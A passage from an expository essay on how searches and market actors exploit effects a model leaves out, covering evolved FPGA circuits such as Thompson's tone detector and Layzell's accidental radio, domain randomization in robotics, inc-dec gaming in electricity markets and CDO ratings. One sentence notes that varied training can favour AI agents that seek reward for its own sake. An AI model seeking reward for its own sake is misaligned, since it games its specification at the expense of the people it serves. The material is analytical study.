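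Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models of mazes on 500 recorded steps per network, then corrected them with 1,600 comparisons. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, this raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number of comparisons from randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%. In 20 by 20 mazes, the share rose from 87.9% to 94.9%, compared with 93.2% for random choice. The original errors were bad estimates, because the recordings included walls but covered too few of the possible moves.

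These results are preliminary. A program that knew the true outcomes supplied all the answers, so the experiments do not show how well human judges would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured how accurate the predictions were, not whether a planner then succeeded, and Lutter and colleagues show that accurate predictions do not guarantee successful planning. Comparisons also carry little information, and a model trained from scratch needed about a million of them to match what it could learn from 1,000 recorded steps. In two tasks with continuous motion, choosing questions by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random when both versions made many small updates.

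Human judges might notice a dependency that every network in an ensemble lacks, but only if RENEW queries them about it. RENEW searches for disagreement between the networks, so it is likely to miss an omission they share. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a more serious case, a real accident in which a robotaxi failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person. The robotaxi's model lacked that dependency, rather than estimating it badly. If no network in an ensemble can represent a person under the car, the networks will not disagree about whether it is safe to drive.

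## Experiments in which evolved circuits used effects nobody had modelled

Since the 1990s, several groups have evolved electronic circuits by testing every candidate on a physical chip instead of in a model. The gains are real but often depend on the conditions during the search, and may disappear if the temperature, the nearby equipment or the chip changes.

### A tone detector without a clock

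Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, described the best-known of these circuits in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire by loading a string of bits. The search could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's logic cells, each connected to its immediate neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits set what these 100 cells computed and where they sent their signals.

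The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. The circuit therefore had to measure intervals tens of thousands of times longer than the delay through a cell, which many people thought was impossible.

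Thompson started with 50 random strings and loaded each one onto the chip. A test consisted of five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and the score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. Thompson bred the other 49 from parents chosen with a preference for high scores, and randomly changed an average of 2.7 bits in each.

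The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that merely connected its input to its output earned a few points. The search got stuck on such circuits until Thompson rescaled the measurements so that they scored zero.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied the input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

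During the search, the output showed waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Each cell is a group of transistors that amplifies its input, and its voltage passes through every value between the levels that represent 0 and 1. Designers can treat the cell as a logic gate that outputs only 0 or 1 if they follow certain rules, such as letting signals loop back only at the tick of a clock. Thompson's search had no such rules, so it could keep any circuit that worked, including those that depended on behaviour the digital model leaves out.

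### Cells that mattered without being connected

Thompson first traced the wiring backwards from the output to find which parts of the circuit contributed to it. Only about half of the cells had a wired path to the output, even an indirect one.

Thompson then used a program to find the largest set of cells that the circuit could do without. The program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, also chosen at random, and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another. Thompson put the working circuit at 32 cells.

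Some of the cells that could not be clamped without impairing the circuit had no path to the output. Clamping one in the top left corner did little harm, adding occasional stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping another severely impaired the circuit, although no other cell received the result of its computation. According to the wiring diagram, clamping either cell should have had no effect. Clamping can therefore reveal dependencies that the designer's model rules out, in other systems as well as in circuits.

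The clamping test needs sensitive measurements. Some cells had so little influence that clamping any one of them caused no detectable loss of performance, but the loss was obvious once the program had clamped them all. Thompson settled these cases by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes to catch rare spikes.

Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not claim to know which. Later analysis showed that these cells lie on or beside the route of signals whose timing is critical, and changing the delays of those signals in a simulation had a similar effect to disturbing the cells.

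The central timing mechanism is more puzzling. While the input is high, all detectable activity in the circuit stops within a few tens of nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output correctly reflects how long the input had been high. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components reproduced this. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), say only that the mechanism was "possibly parasitic capacitance", the unintended storage of charge between parts of a chip.

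### How badly the circuit failed

When Thompson moved the circuit, it failed less severely than in popular retellings, which often say that it stopped working. Electromagnetic coupling, which some retellings name as the explanation, was one of Thompson's guesses about a few peripheral cells.

Thompson loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, while another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations in the new place, the population recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved the population back, the leading circuit again got worse, but another worked perfectly. The circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same type.

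Temperature had a similarly gradual effect. During the run, the chip's case had stayed within 5 °C of about 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Both changes shifted the frequency at which the output switched. For a small fraction of the time, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts in the warm test and the output for the 1 kHz tone rose to 5 volts in the cool test. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) gives the circuit an operating range of ±5 °C, which is right if it means the range of perfect operation.

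Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, a trade-press column, concludes from Thompson's circuit that a design people cannot fully understand is hard, or even impossible, to verify fully. Engineers can still sometimes rule out a particular failure in such a design. The later analysis of Thompson's circuit found that every high half-cycle of the input returns all the logic gates to the same state, so the circuit is very unlikely to drift slowly into a fault.

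Other evolved circuits did fail outright when moved. The manufacturer discontinued Thompson's type of chip, and for about two decades engineers lacked a modern FPGA with a published bit format. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used a modern FPGA whose format other engineers had reverse-engineered. They evolved an oscillator to produce a set frequency and loaded it onto three more chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at a different frequency, about 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and the output returned when the chip cooled.

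Whitley and colleagues' oscillator was a weaker design to begin with, since its frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz even on the chip it evolved on. Differences between chips were also part of the problem. When the team loaded one simple hand-made oscillator onto four chips, it ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. They had not yet recreated the tone detector, so their work doesn't show whether it would have degraded gently or failed on modern hardware.

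### An oscillator that was really a radio

Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator on a board Layzell had built, where a search could connect 10 transistors through programmable switches. The score depended on how close the output frequency was to the target and how steady it stayed over 20 samples taken in 2 milliseconds. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise, to give the search somewhere to start.

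Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target. But Layzell found with an oscilloscope that some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They seem to have picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them. The signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch with extremely high resistance, served as the aerial. Many of the non-oscillating circuits were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near.

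Layzell gave no credit for frequencies of 60 Hz or less, so that the 50 Hz hum of the mains would not count as oscillation. This worked against mains hum, the one kind of interference Layzell had anticipated.

Thompson's circuit did what he wanted, although how it did so was unexplained. Layzell wanted an oscillator, but the evolved circuit was a radio that relied on signals from nearby computers and would fall silent without them. This is specification gaming made possible by an unmodelled dependency, since the score would have been a fair test of an oscillator in a room with no radio signals.

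The true oscillators also depended on hidden conditions. When Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30% (7.5 kHz at 25 kHz). A simulated circuit did not oscillate, even with all the stray capacitance Layzell expected to find. Bird and Layzell think the programmable switches almost certainly played an important part, but nobody could probe inside them.

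In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because its 10-megohm input gave current a path to ground. This is one of the few cases in which the experimenters confirmed the mechanism. In a simulation, they replaced the oscilloscope with a plain resistor, and the circuit worked.

Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked with the iron on or off if they were loaded afresh, so they didn't need the iron itself. Bird and Layzell conclude that they were sensitive to tiny disturbances in their power supply. They also failed if the computer set the switches in a different order while loading them, so they probably depended on some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that unplugging the iron disturbed.

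### Why the experimenters wanted this to happen

Bird and Layzell regard the evolved radio mainly as a success and compare it to the evolution of the ear. The small bones that carry sound in mammals' ears evolved from bones that first supported gills and later jaws. Similarly, the evolutionary search turned circuit-board tracks into an aerial, although it was not set up to produce a radio.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced their evolved radio, because its programmer would have had to decide in advance which outside influences exist and how each one affects the circuit. Nobody would have included the radio emissions of the computer running the experiment.

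The only earlier example they know of is a device Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. He put electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where threads of iron grew along the paths of strongest current and dissolved where no current flowed. He rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current. In about half a day, one device grew into an "ear" that could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. Others came to detect magnetism or acidity.

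Bird and Layzell accept that circuits like theirs often generalise badly. They compare these circuits to organisms in very stable habitats, which can specialise safely. Engineers can get circuits that are easier to understand by restricting the search to conventional designs, but they then lose any advantages of unconventional ones.

It is uncertain how much unmodelled effects help a search. Nobody needed the radio, and although Thompson thought the tone detector used much less silicon than a human design would, he admitted that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues give firmer evidence that unmodelled physics can help in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020). They evolved circuits on an array of 256 configurable transistors to steer a small wheeled robot around obstacles. All ten runs succeeded, after 617 generations on average in one set.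 When they bypassed the transistors and left only the wiring, or replaced the array with simulated units that had no behaviour over time, every run failed within the limit of 12,000 generations. A small simulated neural network with a structure suited to the task also succeeded in all ten runs, though it took 1,806 generations on average, so the physical chip was not the only medium that worked.

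### Scoring each design under varied conditions

As a remedy, Thompson himself planned to score each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and with varied supply voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would do badly on the others and leave few descendants. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer.

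How a search combines scores from different chips affects which design it keeps. Suppose one design scores 100 on nine chips and 0 on the tenth, which lacks a quirk the design relies on, while another scores 88 on all ten. A search that uses average scores will keep the first design, which averages 90, but a search that uses worst scores will keep the second.

Testers can also miss the dependence because of which chips they sample. If 5% of all chips lack the quirk, ten chips picked at random will all have it about 60% of the time, and then even the worst score won't show that the circuit depends on it.

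Thompson carried out a version of the plan with five chips instead of ten. Whitley and colleagues describe the apparatus, which Thompson called the Evolvatron in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). Thompson let the final population of tone detectors evolve further on chips held at the limits of an operating range, which covered temperature, supply voltage, differences in manufacture and packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. Some robustness emerged in four of the five cases. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) continued the work, which Garvie and colleagues say met "with some success".

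Garvie and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on their transistor array. In ten runs, they scored circuits only on the top half of the chip. Every resulting circuit steered the robot well from the top half but failed when moved to the bottom half, where in one run the robot spun on the spot. In ten more runs, they chose the half at random for each test, and every resulting circuit worked on both.

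The contrast is nearly as large as it could be, but it covers only conditions used in the scoring. Garvie and colleagues had a single chip, so they could not test the circuits on one that the search had not used. They expect the method to work across chips too, and say that the proper test would be to score circuits on many chips and then try them on new ones.

Varied tests do not always lead to general designs. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies three-bit numbers, scoring the candidates on a new random sample of inputs in every generation. They never got a circuit that worked for all inputs, probably because success on some products is weak evidence of success on others, whereas a circuit that works at 20 °C and 40 °C will probably work at 30 °C.

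A circuit's score can also depend on what happened before the test. When Garvie and colleagues evolved circuits to recognise spoken words, some circuits scored better the more often they were tested, most likely because charge was building up in the chip. These circuits spread through the population and scores rose, until a new variant discharged the chip and scores fell suddenly. The researchers then loaded random configurations onto the chip between tests, and all the circuits they found after that kept their scores over long trials.

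Engineers can also let a circuit fail and then evolve it again in place, much as Thompson's population recovered within 100 generations. Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues explored this at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for missions to extreme environments, and recovered circuits at up to 280 °C (*High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, 2004). Nobody has to foresee the conditions, but engineers need a way to score candidates on the spot. Layzell pointed out that a system in continuous use cannot stop to try out new behaviours.

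### Noise and randomised simulators in robotics

Testing thousands of candidates on a physical robot is slow, so roboticists usually search in a simulator and accept the risk that some gains will exist only there. They adapt Thompson's remedy by randomly changing the simulator's friction, sensor readings and motor strength from one trial to the next, so that a controller that needs a particular value fails too often to be selected. Engineers now call this domain randomization. Training AI agents in many different environments follows the same reasoning, although it can also favour agents that seek reward for its own sake.

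The idea goes back at least to the 1990s. Layzell's 1998 report describes Nick Jakobi's "minimal simulations", which modelled only the few features of the robot and its surroundings that the task required. The remaining features were unreliable, and random variation kept controllers from depending on them. Jakobi's controllers coped with very noisy conditions, and one made an eight-legged robot walk and avoid obstacles.

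Garvie and colleagues used a noisy simulator for their robot in 2020, while the evolving circuits ran on the real chip. They measured how the robot's motors and distance sensors behaved, then added random noise at matching levels. They also scored each controller over several noisy trials. Afterwards they connected the best circuits to the physical robot and compared its scores with those in simulation:

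| Task | Real score as a share of simulated score |
|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 95.1% |
| Finding a coloured target in an empty arena | 96.3% |
| Finding the target among obstacles | 93.1% |

These losses are small, and much smaller than those of the controllers that Ha and Schmidhuber evolved in their least random model of Doom. The robot also found its target when Garvie and colleagues changed the layout of the simulated arena. But each figure comes from ten trials of one controller on one robot, in an arena that the simulation closely matched.

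Some of the remaining loss occurred because the simulator assumed a perfectly flat floor. The real floor was slightly uneven, and the robot moved more slowly in the uneven places. Noise in the motors and sensors had not compensated for this unmodelled effect. Garvie and colleagues had to model a larger change themselves when they wanted the robot to find its target on a laboratory floor with several dark objects around it. They put black markers along the walls of the simulated arena and ran the evolution again. The new controller found a red box from as far as 160 cm away, the limit of what the camera could resolve.

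## Electricity markets and credit ratings

Garvie and colleagues wrote the simulator that their robot controllers depended on, so they could change it when its errors led the search to bad controllers. In electricity markets and credit ratings, one institution maintains the model and others search for profitable plans under it. A power company only has to predict what the market will pay for, and a bank only has to predict what a rating agency will approve, even if they don't believe the institution's simplified model of the grid or of mortgage defaults.

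### How a zonal market schedules power the grid cannot carry

Most trade in physical electricity in Europe takes place the day before delivery. Producers offer power at various prices, and the market accepts the cheapest offers until they cover demand. The most expensive accepted offer sets a single price for the whole zone, which is usually a country. The calculation accounts for the limits of power lines between zones, but it assumes that power can flow without limit between any two points within a zone. CEER's *Redispatching Arrangements in Europe against the Background of the Clean Energy Package* (2021), a report by Europe's energy regulators, calls this treating the grid as a "copper plate".

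Real lines overheat, so the system operator, the company that runs the grid, has to correct the schedule before delivery, which is called redispatch. The operator pays plants beyond the bottleneck to generate more and has plants behind it generate less. Where a market sets the terms, the plants behind the bottleneck buy back the power they have sold but will not generate. They gain whenever the buy-back price is lower than the cost of generating.

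The designers of these markets know that transmission lines have limits. According to Holmberg (2024), in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*, Europe has kept large zones mainly for political reasons, since it is hard to charge people in one region more than people in another. The day-ahead model leaves out the line limits within each zone, but everyone involved knows about them, including the producers.

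### Selling power and buying it back

In this invented case, a zone has a windy north, a populous south and a line between them that can carry 100 MW. Northern plants can supply 120 MW for €30 per MWh. Southern plants cost €50, and the zone needs some of them, so the day-ahead price is €50. The schedule includes all 120 MW from the north, 20 MW more than the line can carry. Each hour, the operator therefore has to sell 20 MWh back to northern plants at €30 and buy 20 MWh in the south at €50, losing €400.

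An old northern plant costs €60 per MWh to run. The zonal price is €50, so an offer at that cost would keep the plant off the schedule. Its owner instead offers 1 MWh at €30, sells it at the zonal price, and buys it back in redispatch at €30. The owner earns €20 without generating any electricity. The scheduled flow rises from 120 MW to 121 MW, and the operator loses another €20, which customers pay through grid charges.

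| Idle 1 MW plants playing the game | Scheduled flow | Actual flow | Operator's loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 MW | 100 MW | €400 |
| 1 | 121 MW | 100 MW | €420 |
| 50 | 170 MW | 100 MW | €1,400 |

This is called the increase-decrease game, or inc-dec game, because the owner increases the plant's scheduled output and then decreases it for a profit. The profit lasts as long as the day-ahead market omits the line and the line stays congested.

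The plant's owner did not influence either price. Hirth and Schlecht (2020), in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, solved a model of such a market and found that the game is profitable even under perfect competition, despite claims that it requires market power. They attribute this to the inconsistency of trading the same energy first in a market that ignores location and then in one that accounts for it. Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Management Games in Electricity Markets*, found that playing the game remained rational even when producers did not know their competitors' costs and were unsure whether the line would be congested. None of the seven variations they tried eliminated it.

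Market power can still make the game much more expensive. If a few companies own all the northern plants, they can push the buy-back price down, for example from €30 to €10, and double their profit to €40 per MWh. Holmberg cites a 2021 paper by Pavlovic and colleagues, which argues that the game would be a much smaller problem in practice without local market power. This is compatible with the theory, which shows that small producers can profit but doesn't show how much.

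Producers on the other side of the bottleneck can also game the market. If northern plants could supply the whole zone, the day-ahead price would be €30. Southern owners would then sell nothing the day before and wait for redispatch, where the operator has to pay them €50. In Holmberg's model, this does less harm than the inc-dec game because every producer receives the price that its location justifies. In practice, it forces the operator to find a lot of power at short notice, when fewer plants can still start up.

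The inc-dec game also adds a delayed cost to the hourly one, because it changes where companies build. In the invented case, each megawatt of northern capacity earns €20 for every congested hour even if it never runs. With 3,000 congested hours a year, that is €60,000. A southern plant that costs €60 to run earns nothing, although the south is where the zone lacks capacity. Holmberg concludes that the game rewards investment behind the bottleneck, which adds to the congestion.

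The standard alternative is nodal pricing, which gives each point on the grid its own price and accounts for the limits of the transmission lines the day before delivery. Northern customers would then pay €30 instead of €50. Southern customers would still pay €50 but would no longer pay for redispatch, so all customers would gain. Holmberg proves that this holds in the model whenever producers play the inc-dec game.

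### What the game has cost

California opened an electricity market with two zones in the late 1990s and managed congestion within them much as in the invented case. Hertie School's *Study EU proposal on overloaded power lines would invite gaming* reports that companies including Enron played the game, that regulators had judged the design flawed by 1999, and that gaming contributed to the energy crisis of 2000–01. California switched to nodal pricing in 2009. All deregulated US markets now use it, and Holmberg writes that the game is less of a problem there.

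In Britain, the trouble started after the Scottish market joined that of England and Wales in 2005, because the lines across the border often could not carry all of Scotland's surplus electricity. According to Holmberg, the energy regulator Ofgem estimated in 2011 that inc-dec gaming at the border, which needs no market power, had added £19–36 million to redispatch costs, and that the abuse of market power had added £106–115 million.

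Ofgem introduced a licence condition in 2012 that forbids generators to exploit their position behind a bottleneck. Ofgem (2024) lists five companies that had paid a total of £78.2 million for breaches since the start of 2023. The largest payment, £33.14 million, came from the Beatrice offshore wind farm, which had charged too much to reduce its output and described the breach as unintentional. These sums are penalties for excessive prices, so they do not measure the pure inc-dec game.

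The licence condition limits prices, but a wind farm can also profit by overstating how much electricity it would have produced. When the grid is full, the operator pays British wind farms to switch off and bases the payment on each farm's own forecast of its output (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). A farm that could generate 100 MWh but forecasts 110 is paid for 10 MWh it could not have generated. Bloomberg's reporters compared forecasts with output at 121 farms. They found that 27 overstated their output by at least 20%, according to City A.M.'s *Ofgem to investigate claims of wind farms overcharging billpayers millions*.

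Accounts differ on the resulting cost. City A.M. and Energy Live News (2024) both put it at about £51 million since 2018, which is less than £10 million a year. Holmberg attributes an estimate of about £100 million a year to the same Bloomberg investigation. The two news reports appeared within days of the investigation and agree, so Bloomberg probably published the lower figure.

The sums were larger in Italy, where Bloomberg estimated, according to Holmberg, that producers earned about €800 million a year from redispatch premiums. Redispatch and similar corrections there cost €1,470 million in 2020 and €1,055 million in 2021, but only €63 million in 2022. Italy had added equipment at critical points in the grid, adjusted line limits to the weather, improved its forecasts and redrawn its zones. With less congestion, producers also had less opportunity for gaming, which reduced the corrections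 further. Because these changes came close together, we cannot tell from the fall in costs how much of the earlier cost was due to gaming.

Redispatch costs can be high even when no one is gaming the market. Germany spent €2,808 million on redispatch in 2022, more than half the European Union total, although it paid plants their estimated costs instead of a market price. Germany has one large zone and a congested grid, so a schedule that ignores grid limits within the zone needs heavy correction even when producers offer power honestly.

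### Changing the payment, the model or the grid

Germany's system makes this game unprofitable. If the old plant's owner had to hand back the €60 saved by not generating, they would lose €10 by selling at €50. CEER considers this cost-based method the best choice for zonal markets. However, it requires the regulator to estimate each participant's costs, which is harder for a factory that reduces its consumption than for a gas plant. Market-based redispatch is the default under EU law, with an exception where congestion is so regular and predictable that a market-based system would lead to regular strategic bidding.

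According to Holmberg, Hirth and colleagues estimated in 2019 that market-based redispatch would increase Germany's redispatch volume by 300–700%. Brandt, Bensmann and Hanke-Rauschenbach (2025) report in *Negative redispatch power for green hydrogen production* that German grid operators had nevertheless set up regional redispatch markets by the end of 2024. Those markets could test the forecast.

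Holmberg's own proposals mostly keep the zones as they are. The operator could buy southern power before the day-ahead market opens and have the plants sell it in that market. It would have to pay them €20 per MWh above the day-ahead price because they would give up the chance to sell in redispatch, but it would save the same €20 later. If it bought enough, northern plants would set the day-ahead price and the inc-dec game would no longer be profitable. Sweden's operator signed somewhat similar contracts with a nuclear reactor in 2020 and a heat and power plant in 2021.

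Paying the old northern plant to stay out of the market also costs €20 and saves €20, but it shrinks the northern supply. This makes expensive southern plants more likely to set the price and other northern owners more likely to be able to game the market. Grid charges that vary by location can partly substitute for local prices. For new wind farms in congested areas, Holmberg favours an Irish proposal to connect them quickly but give them no guaranteed access for up to five years, with no compensation if the operator reduces their output.

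A payment rule meant to prevent gaming can create new opportunities for it. One proposal would pay flexible consumers for being available for redispatch, whether or not the operator calls on them, so that they gain nothing from creating congestion. *Analysis of a capacity-based redispatch mechanism* (2025) finds that the availability payment gives them a reason to change their consumption in undesirable ways.

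Smaller zones make the model match the grid more closely, but Holmberg notes that they also make it harder to trade power far in advance, make investments riskier and create losers whom politicians have to face. The model still omits some constraints. For example, day-ahead markets in the United States normally leave out voltage, so producers might still be able to exploit voltage limits.

### Making safe claims out of risky loans

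Credit rating agencies grade debt by how likely it is to go unpaid, from AAA (safest) to D (default). Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, they extended this scale to structured finance, in which a bank pools many loans and sells claims on the pool. In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) explain how this produces claims safer than the loans behind them.

Suppose a pool holds two loans that each repay €1 or nothing, and each defaults with probability 0.10. The bank sells two claims, called tranches, that each promise €1. The junior tranche takes the first loss, so it fails if either loan defaults. The senior tranche fails only if both do. The probability of that depends on the default correlation ρ, which is 0 if the loans default independently and 1 if they always default together:

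P(both default) = p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

| Default correlation | Risk of the senior tranche | Risk of the junior tranche |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two risks always add up to 0.20, so pooling and tranching do not reduce risk on average. They move it to the junior tranche, by an amount that depends on the correlation. An agency that assumes a correlation of zero when it is actually 0.5 understates the senior tranche's risk by a factor of 5.5.

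Agencies could ignore correlation when they rated one company's bond at a time, but they had to estimate it for pools, and that estimate can be badly wrong if the model omits a shared influence. In another invented case, house prices rise in nine years out of ten, and in those years each loan defaults with probability 0.05, independently of the others. In the tenth year prices fall, and the probability rises to 0.55. Over all years, each loan still has a default risk of 0.10. But an agency with data only from years of rising prices would see independent defaults at a rate of 0.05 and put the senior tranche's risk at 0.25%, and more data from such years would only make it more confident in that figure. The true risk is 3.25%, thirteen times as high.

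Coval and colleagues report that in March 2007 an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, discovered that the rating agency Fitch was using a model in which house prices always rose. There was also little history to learn from, because lenders had made few loans to risky, or subprime, borrowers until recently. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, while the quality of the borrowers declined. They argue that demand for the highly rated tranches helped to make borrowing cheap and inflate house prices. The ratings therefore influenced the defaults they were meant to predict, as in the Lucas critique.

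### Securities built from other tranches

A bank can repeat the process with junior tranches. If loans default independently, a junior tranche from the two-loan pool fails 19% of the time. Two such tranches from separate pools can back a new senior claim that fails only when both tranches fail, which happens 3.6% of the time. If all four loans instead default together, the new claim fails 10% of the time.

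A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of debts divided into tranches, and a CDO-squared is a CDO built from the tranches of other CDOs. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 CDOs of 100 bonds each, where every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years. A bond in default still repaid half its value. The default correlation was 0.20 within each pool and zero between pools. The junior tranche of each CDO absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool, the middle tranche losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche the rest.

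The bonds merited a BB+ rating, just below what investors consider safe. The senior tranches, which made up 88% of each CDO, merited AAA. The middle tranches merited only BBB−, but when Coval and colleagues pooled all 40 of them and divided the pool again, both the new senior tranche and the new middle tranche merited AAA.

When they then raised the default probability from 5% to 7.5%, the middle tranche of the CDO-squared fell from AAA to BBB−. At 10%, it lost half its expected payoff and fell below the lowest grade on the rating scale. The senior tranches of the original CDOs lost only 0.01% of their expected payoff, though their rating fell to A+. Raising the correlation within pools from 0.20 to 0.60 reduced the expected payoff of the CDO-squared's middle tranche by a quarter.

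The second round of pooling amplifies small errors because it relies on the middle tranches failing independently. Portfolio selection magnifies errors in a similar way, but here the bank designs the assets as well as choosing among them. The simulation favours the CDO-squared because defaults in different pools never move together, whereas a nationwide fall in house prices would affect every pool of mortgages at once. Many real CDOs were in effect CDO-squareds, because they held tranches of mortgage pools.

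Even an accurate rating left out a dependency that mattered to investors. A rating measures how likely a loss is, but not whether it will come when everything else is also losing value. A bond that fails only after a rare hurricane can have the same rating as a senior tranche that fails only in a deep recession. In a large pool, the bad luck of individual borrowers averages out, so losses depend mostly on the state of the economy. Investors should therefore have demanded a higher return on senior tranches than on company bonds with the same rating, but Coval and colleagues find that the extra return they got was far too small.

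In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and similar debts, and 14% of those it had initially rated AAA. Of 30 such tranches that Merrill Lynch had sold as AAA that year, 27 fell to "junk". An index of BBB-rated mortgage securities from early 2007 fell from a high of 98 to about 5 by August 2008.

### Ratings that went beyond the model

If bad inputs were the whole explanation, the agencies' ratings should have matched their models. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, tested this with records of 916 CDOs from one of the three major agencies, which they do not name. The agency's model calculated how much each CDO's asset pool might lose in a scenario as rare as the AAA standard required. If that loss was 30%, the safest 70% of the CDO could be rated AAA.

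On average, 63.4% of a CDO qualified for AAA under the model, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%, a difference of 12.1 percentage points. Of the agency's adjustments, 84% were upward, and the largest went to the CDOs that did worst in the model. For the lowest fifth, the model's AAA share was 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 points. For the highest fifth, it added almost nothing. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since the adjustment is the actual share minus the model's share, but very different pools ended up with similar shares of AAA debt.

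An agency can have good reasons to depart from its model. A CDO may have an experienced manager, insurance or an emergency line of credit, none of which the model included. Griffin and Tang found that these features explained almost none of the variation in the adjustments. The agency might also have relied on a separate analysis of each CDO's cash flows, but in the 408 deals with the necessary data, CDOs that did better in that analysis tended to receive smaller adjustments. Griffin and Tang could not rule out that a factor missing from their data explained the adjustments.

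CDOs with large adjustments were more likely than the others to be downgraded by July 2009, even after Griffin and Tang controlled for the type of CDO and the year of issue. If the adjustments had reflected real strengths, these CDOs should have held up at least as well as the others. The agency would have done better to follow its model, at least on which deals were riskier.

Griffin and Tang also found that the agency had not applied its published limit for AAA. Until the end of March 2007, only about 1% of the AAA tranches met that limit, and more than 90% met only the limit for AA. From April, most new deals met it, but the agency kept judging the old ones by the looser standard. They calculate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published limits, the tranches it rated AAA would have merited BBB on average. At the market's usual prices for those grades, the difference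 was worth $86 billion.

### Issuers who could choose their rater

The banks that put CDOs together were well placed to exploit a lenient model. Griffin and Tang explain that the agencies gave them the rating software for free, so a bank could act as a planner, searching the model by revising a deal until it just qualified. It is harder to establish how far banks filled their pools with loans that the model overrated, because Griffin and Tang lacked market prices for most of the underlying debts. Those prices would have shown whether managers were buying loans that the model rated more highly than traders did.

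A bank that disliked a proposed rating could also pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency, a practice known as rating shopping. Because of the optimizer's curse, shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies independently estimate how much of a CDO deserves AAA, and their errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest estimate will be about 4 points too high on average.

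The evidence for shopping is mixed. Griffin and Tang discuss work by Benmelech and Dlugosz, who found that mortgage-backed CDOs rated by several agencies were less likely to be downgraded than those rated by only one. That fits shopping, because a single rating may be the only favourable one the bank could get. Griffin and Tang found no such difference in their wider sample once they controlled for the year of issue. They caution against reading much into this, since agencies that rate the same CDO may also race to downgrade it to look credible. CDOs with several ratings received adjustments of about the same size as those with one, so shopping does not seem to explain the adjustments.

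### Separating error from incentives and fraud

Tian and colleagues doubled their world model's success rate on Wall by correcting the labels behind its failures, but no similar experiment can test what would have happened in 2006 with the same mortgages and a rating agency that had nothing to gain. The simulation by Coval and colleagues shows that plausible errors in default rates and correlations are enough to ruin a CDO-squared, but not that honest errors caused the actual losses. If borrowers or lenders falsified loan applications, the pools would have defaulted more often than the model predicted, which would have looked like a bad estimate. The agencies also had a reason not to look too closely, since Moody's earned 44% of its revenue in 2006 from rating structured finance.

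The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison within one rating agency. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, studied 355 CDOs that two of the agency's teams had assessed within six months of each other. The ratings team dealt with the banks and assigned the original grades, and the surveillance team monitored the deals afterwards. Both teams used the same model, so any difference in their results had to come from their inputs.

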